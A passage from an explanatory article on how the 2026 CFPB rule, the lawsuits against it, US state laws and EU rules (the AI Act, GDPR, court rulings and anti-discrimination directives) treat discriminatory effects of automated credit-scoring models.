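The two sides also disagree about how the effects test affects automated lending. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that predictive models can "bake in" earlier discrimination, and are likely to do so without disparate-impact liability. The CFPB worries that the test burdens AI developers, discourages models that would expand credit, and pushes lenders to consider race when they set policy. Commenters objected that the agency had given no examples of lenders doing this.

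The CFPB's last concern has some basis, because lenders that search for less discriminatory models use data on race or sex, though they don't have to use it to score applicants. The agency finally answers these arguments by saying that policy cannot override the statute, so even strong evidence that the effects test helps borrowers would not have changed its conclusion.

### Two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, test lenders' models for discrimination and say they have already lost work because lenders are responding to the rule. This is some evidence that lenders are testing less, although both companies have a financial interest in the outcome. One anonymous commenter had told the CFPB to expect little change in banks' compliance programmes, because private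 plaintiffs and states could still bring disparate-impact claims.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and the other plaintiffs want the court to cancel the whole rule. Besides disputing the CFPB's reading of ECOA, they argue that its analysis of costs and benefits was inadequate and that 32 days over Thanksgiving was too short a comment period. They also claim that the acting director, Russell Vought, lacked the legal authority to issue the rule. The court could therefore strike it down without deciding whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The plaintiffs did not ask for a temporary block, according to NCLC, so the rule took effect while the case continued.

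A second lawsuit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October. The plaintiffs are the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is one of the two groups representing them, so it criticises the rule as a participant in the case. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the new suit as widening an "ongoing legal battle", so the first case was still unresolved at that point.

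Borrowers do not have to wait for either case. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, American courts interpret statutes for themselves and need not defer to an agency's view. A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the CFPB's reading. However, the Act protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender might use this protection to defend decisions it made while the rule was in force.

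### What remains in American law

Disparate treatment is still illegal, and a lender could violate that ban by choosing a target to exclude a group. An email in which a manager recommends the two-year label because it will keep out immigrants from a certain country would be strong evidence of that intent. Showing that the lender knew about the effect is usually not enough. If the bank learns that its label leads it to reject far more people in group B and keeps the label because it is cheap, the applicants would still have to show that the bank wanted that result.

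Lenders must also still give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. These reasons can reveal a wrong entry or an unexpected input, but they describe the applicant's file, not the outcome the model predicts. A seasonal worker might learn that the bank rejected them for "irregular income", but not that it had counted borrowers like them as defaulters even when those borrowers repaid in full.

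The law also still requires a scoring system that uses age to be statistically sound, and the lender must check it regularly. The CFPB's official commentary suggests comparing each score band with its rate of late payment. The bank's two-year model would pass this check, as it would pass any test against the label it was trained to predict.

The Fair Housing Act does apply to a model's target, but only for mortgages and other home-related loans, such as those for repairs. It would not cover an ordinary $5,000 personal loan. It also does not prohibit discrimination based on age, marital status or income from public assistance. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation. Repeal would not remove the right to sue, which rests on the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Act. Plaintiffs must still identify a policy that caused the gap,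 and the Wells Fargo borrowers could not do this for a whole class of applicants.

Disparate-impact claims over personal loans, car loans and credit cards now depend mainly on state law. Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, according to NCLC, although not all of these laws allow disparate-impact claims. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal there. Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026. Massachusetts had already required the student lender Earnest, in a settlement, to test its models every year.

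A national lender therefore has a reason to keep testing for disparate impact, even on loans that federal regulators no longer check for it. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* calls the resulting mixture of rules a "compliance minefield". Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race or sex to test for disparities. The CFPB declined because it considered the subject too detailed for a regulation and had no authority over the other laws involved.

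Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in lending and other important decisions, but legislators amended it before that duty took effect. The new version, which starts on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on notices, explanations, the correction of wrong data and human review. These could help an applicant whose file contains a mistake, but they do not require the lender to justify using a label that was recorded accurately.

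### Fewer federal regulators asking

Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for regulation when applicants cannot see the model. An applicant knows only about their own rejection, while an examiner can ask a bank for all its decisions, the label used to train the model and the alternatives the bank considered.

Federal agencies have largely stopped pursuing disparate impact. In August, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. These changes follow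 an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible.

The CFPB's rule also limits one way for lenders to find out whether they have been rejecting good borrowers. ECOA allows "special purpose credit programs" for people who would otherwise be denied credit, but the rule now bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. A bank with no repayment records for part of a racial group can therefore no longer fill the gap with a programme reserved for that group. It could still lend to applicants whose risk it is unsure about, whatever their race.

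### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", except those used to detect fraud. The duties for these systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. A credit model already in use by then will generally be covered only if its design changes significantly.

Most of the duties fall on the "provider", the organisation that develops the system, which may be the bank itself. The provider must manage foreseeable risks to people's fundamental rights and design the system so that people can oversee it. It must also examine its data for bias and gaps, and ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, although representative data would not fix the two-year label.

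Two less prominent requirements come closer to addressing the choice of target. The provider must set out its assumptions about what its data are supposed to measure. Its technical documentation must explain the main design choices, including "what the system is designed to optimise for". A bank would therefore have to record that its model predicts 90 days of arrears within two years, and give its reasons for the design.

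The Act does not require the provider to show that no fairer target was available. Providers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance. Regulators can ask for the documentation, but applicants have no general right to see it. The lender must also assess how its use of the system could affect people's fundamental rights, and report the result to a regulator. How much scrutiny the target gets will depend on whether regulators accept a description of it or ask for evidence that it suits the lender's goal.

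### What European applicants can demand

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may fully automate a significant decision about an applicant only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the applicant can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The case was against SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score, and the company withheld the details as a trade secret. The court rejected the argument that the bureau only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. Otherwise, an applicant could be left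 without an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and the bureau claimed to have decided nothing.

The court also said that any national law authorising automated scoring must provide safeguards, including appropriate statistical procedures and measures to prevent discriminatory effects. An applicant could argue that a procedure that relies on a label biased against their group is not appropriate, but the court did not rule on any particular label.

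In February 2025, the court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of how the check had used their data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the outcome might help. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

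A seasonal worker could learn from this kind of explanation that a steady salary would have raised their score. They would probably not learn that the score predicts late payment instead of final repayment, unless a court treated the predicted outcome as part of the procedure the company must explain.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, comes closer to stating what the goal of a credit assessment should be. It requires lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. A score that predicts only the lender's profit would serve this purpose poorly. But the directive mainly protects people from loans they cannot afford, and it does not give creditworthy applicants a right to a loan.

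The EU rules that most resemble the American effects test are older than the AI Act and apply whether or not a lender uses software. A directive from 2000 prohibits "indirect discrimination" by racial or ethnic origin in services such as credit, and one from 2004 does the same for sex. Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the lender must prove that it has not broken the law. It can do this by showing that its practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If the two-year label puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, the bank would have to explain why it could not use a label closer to final repayment. These directives do not cover age, religion or disability, so applicants disadvantaged on those grounds must rely on national law.
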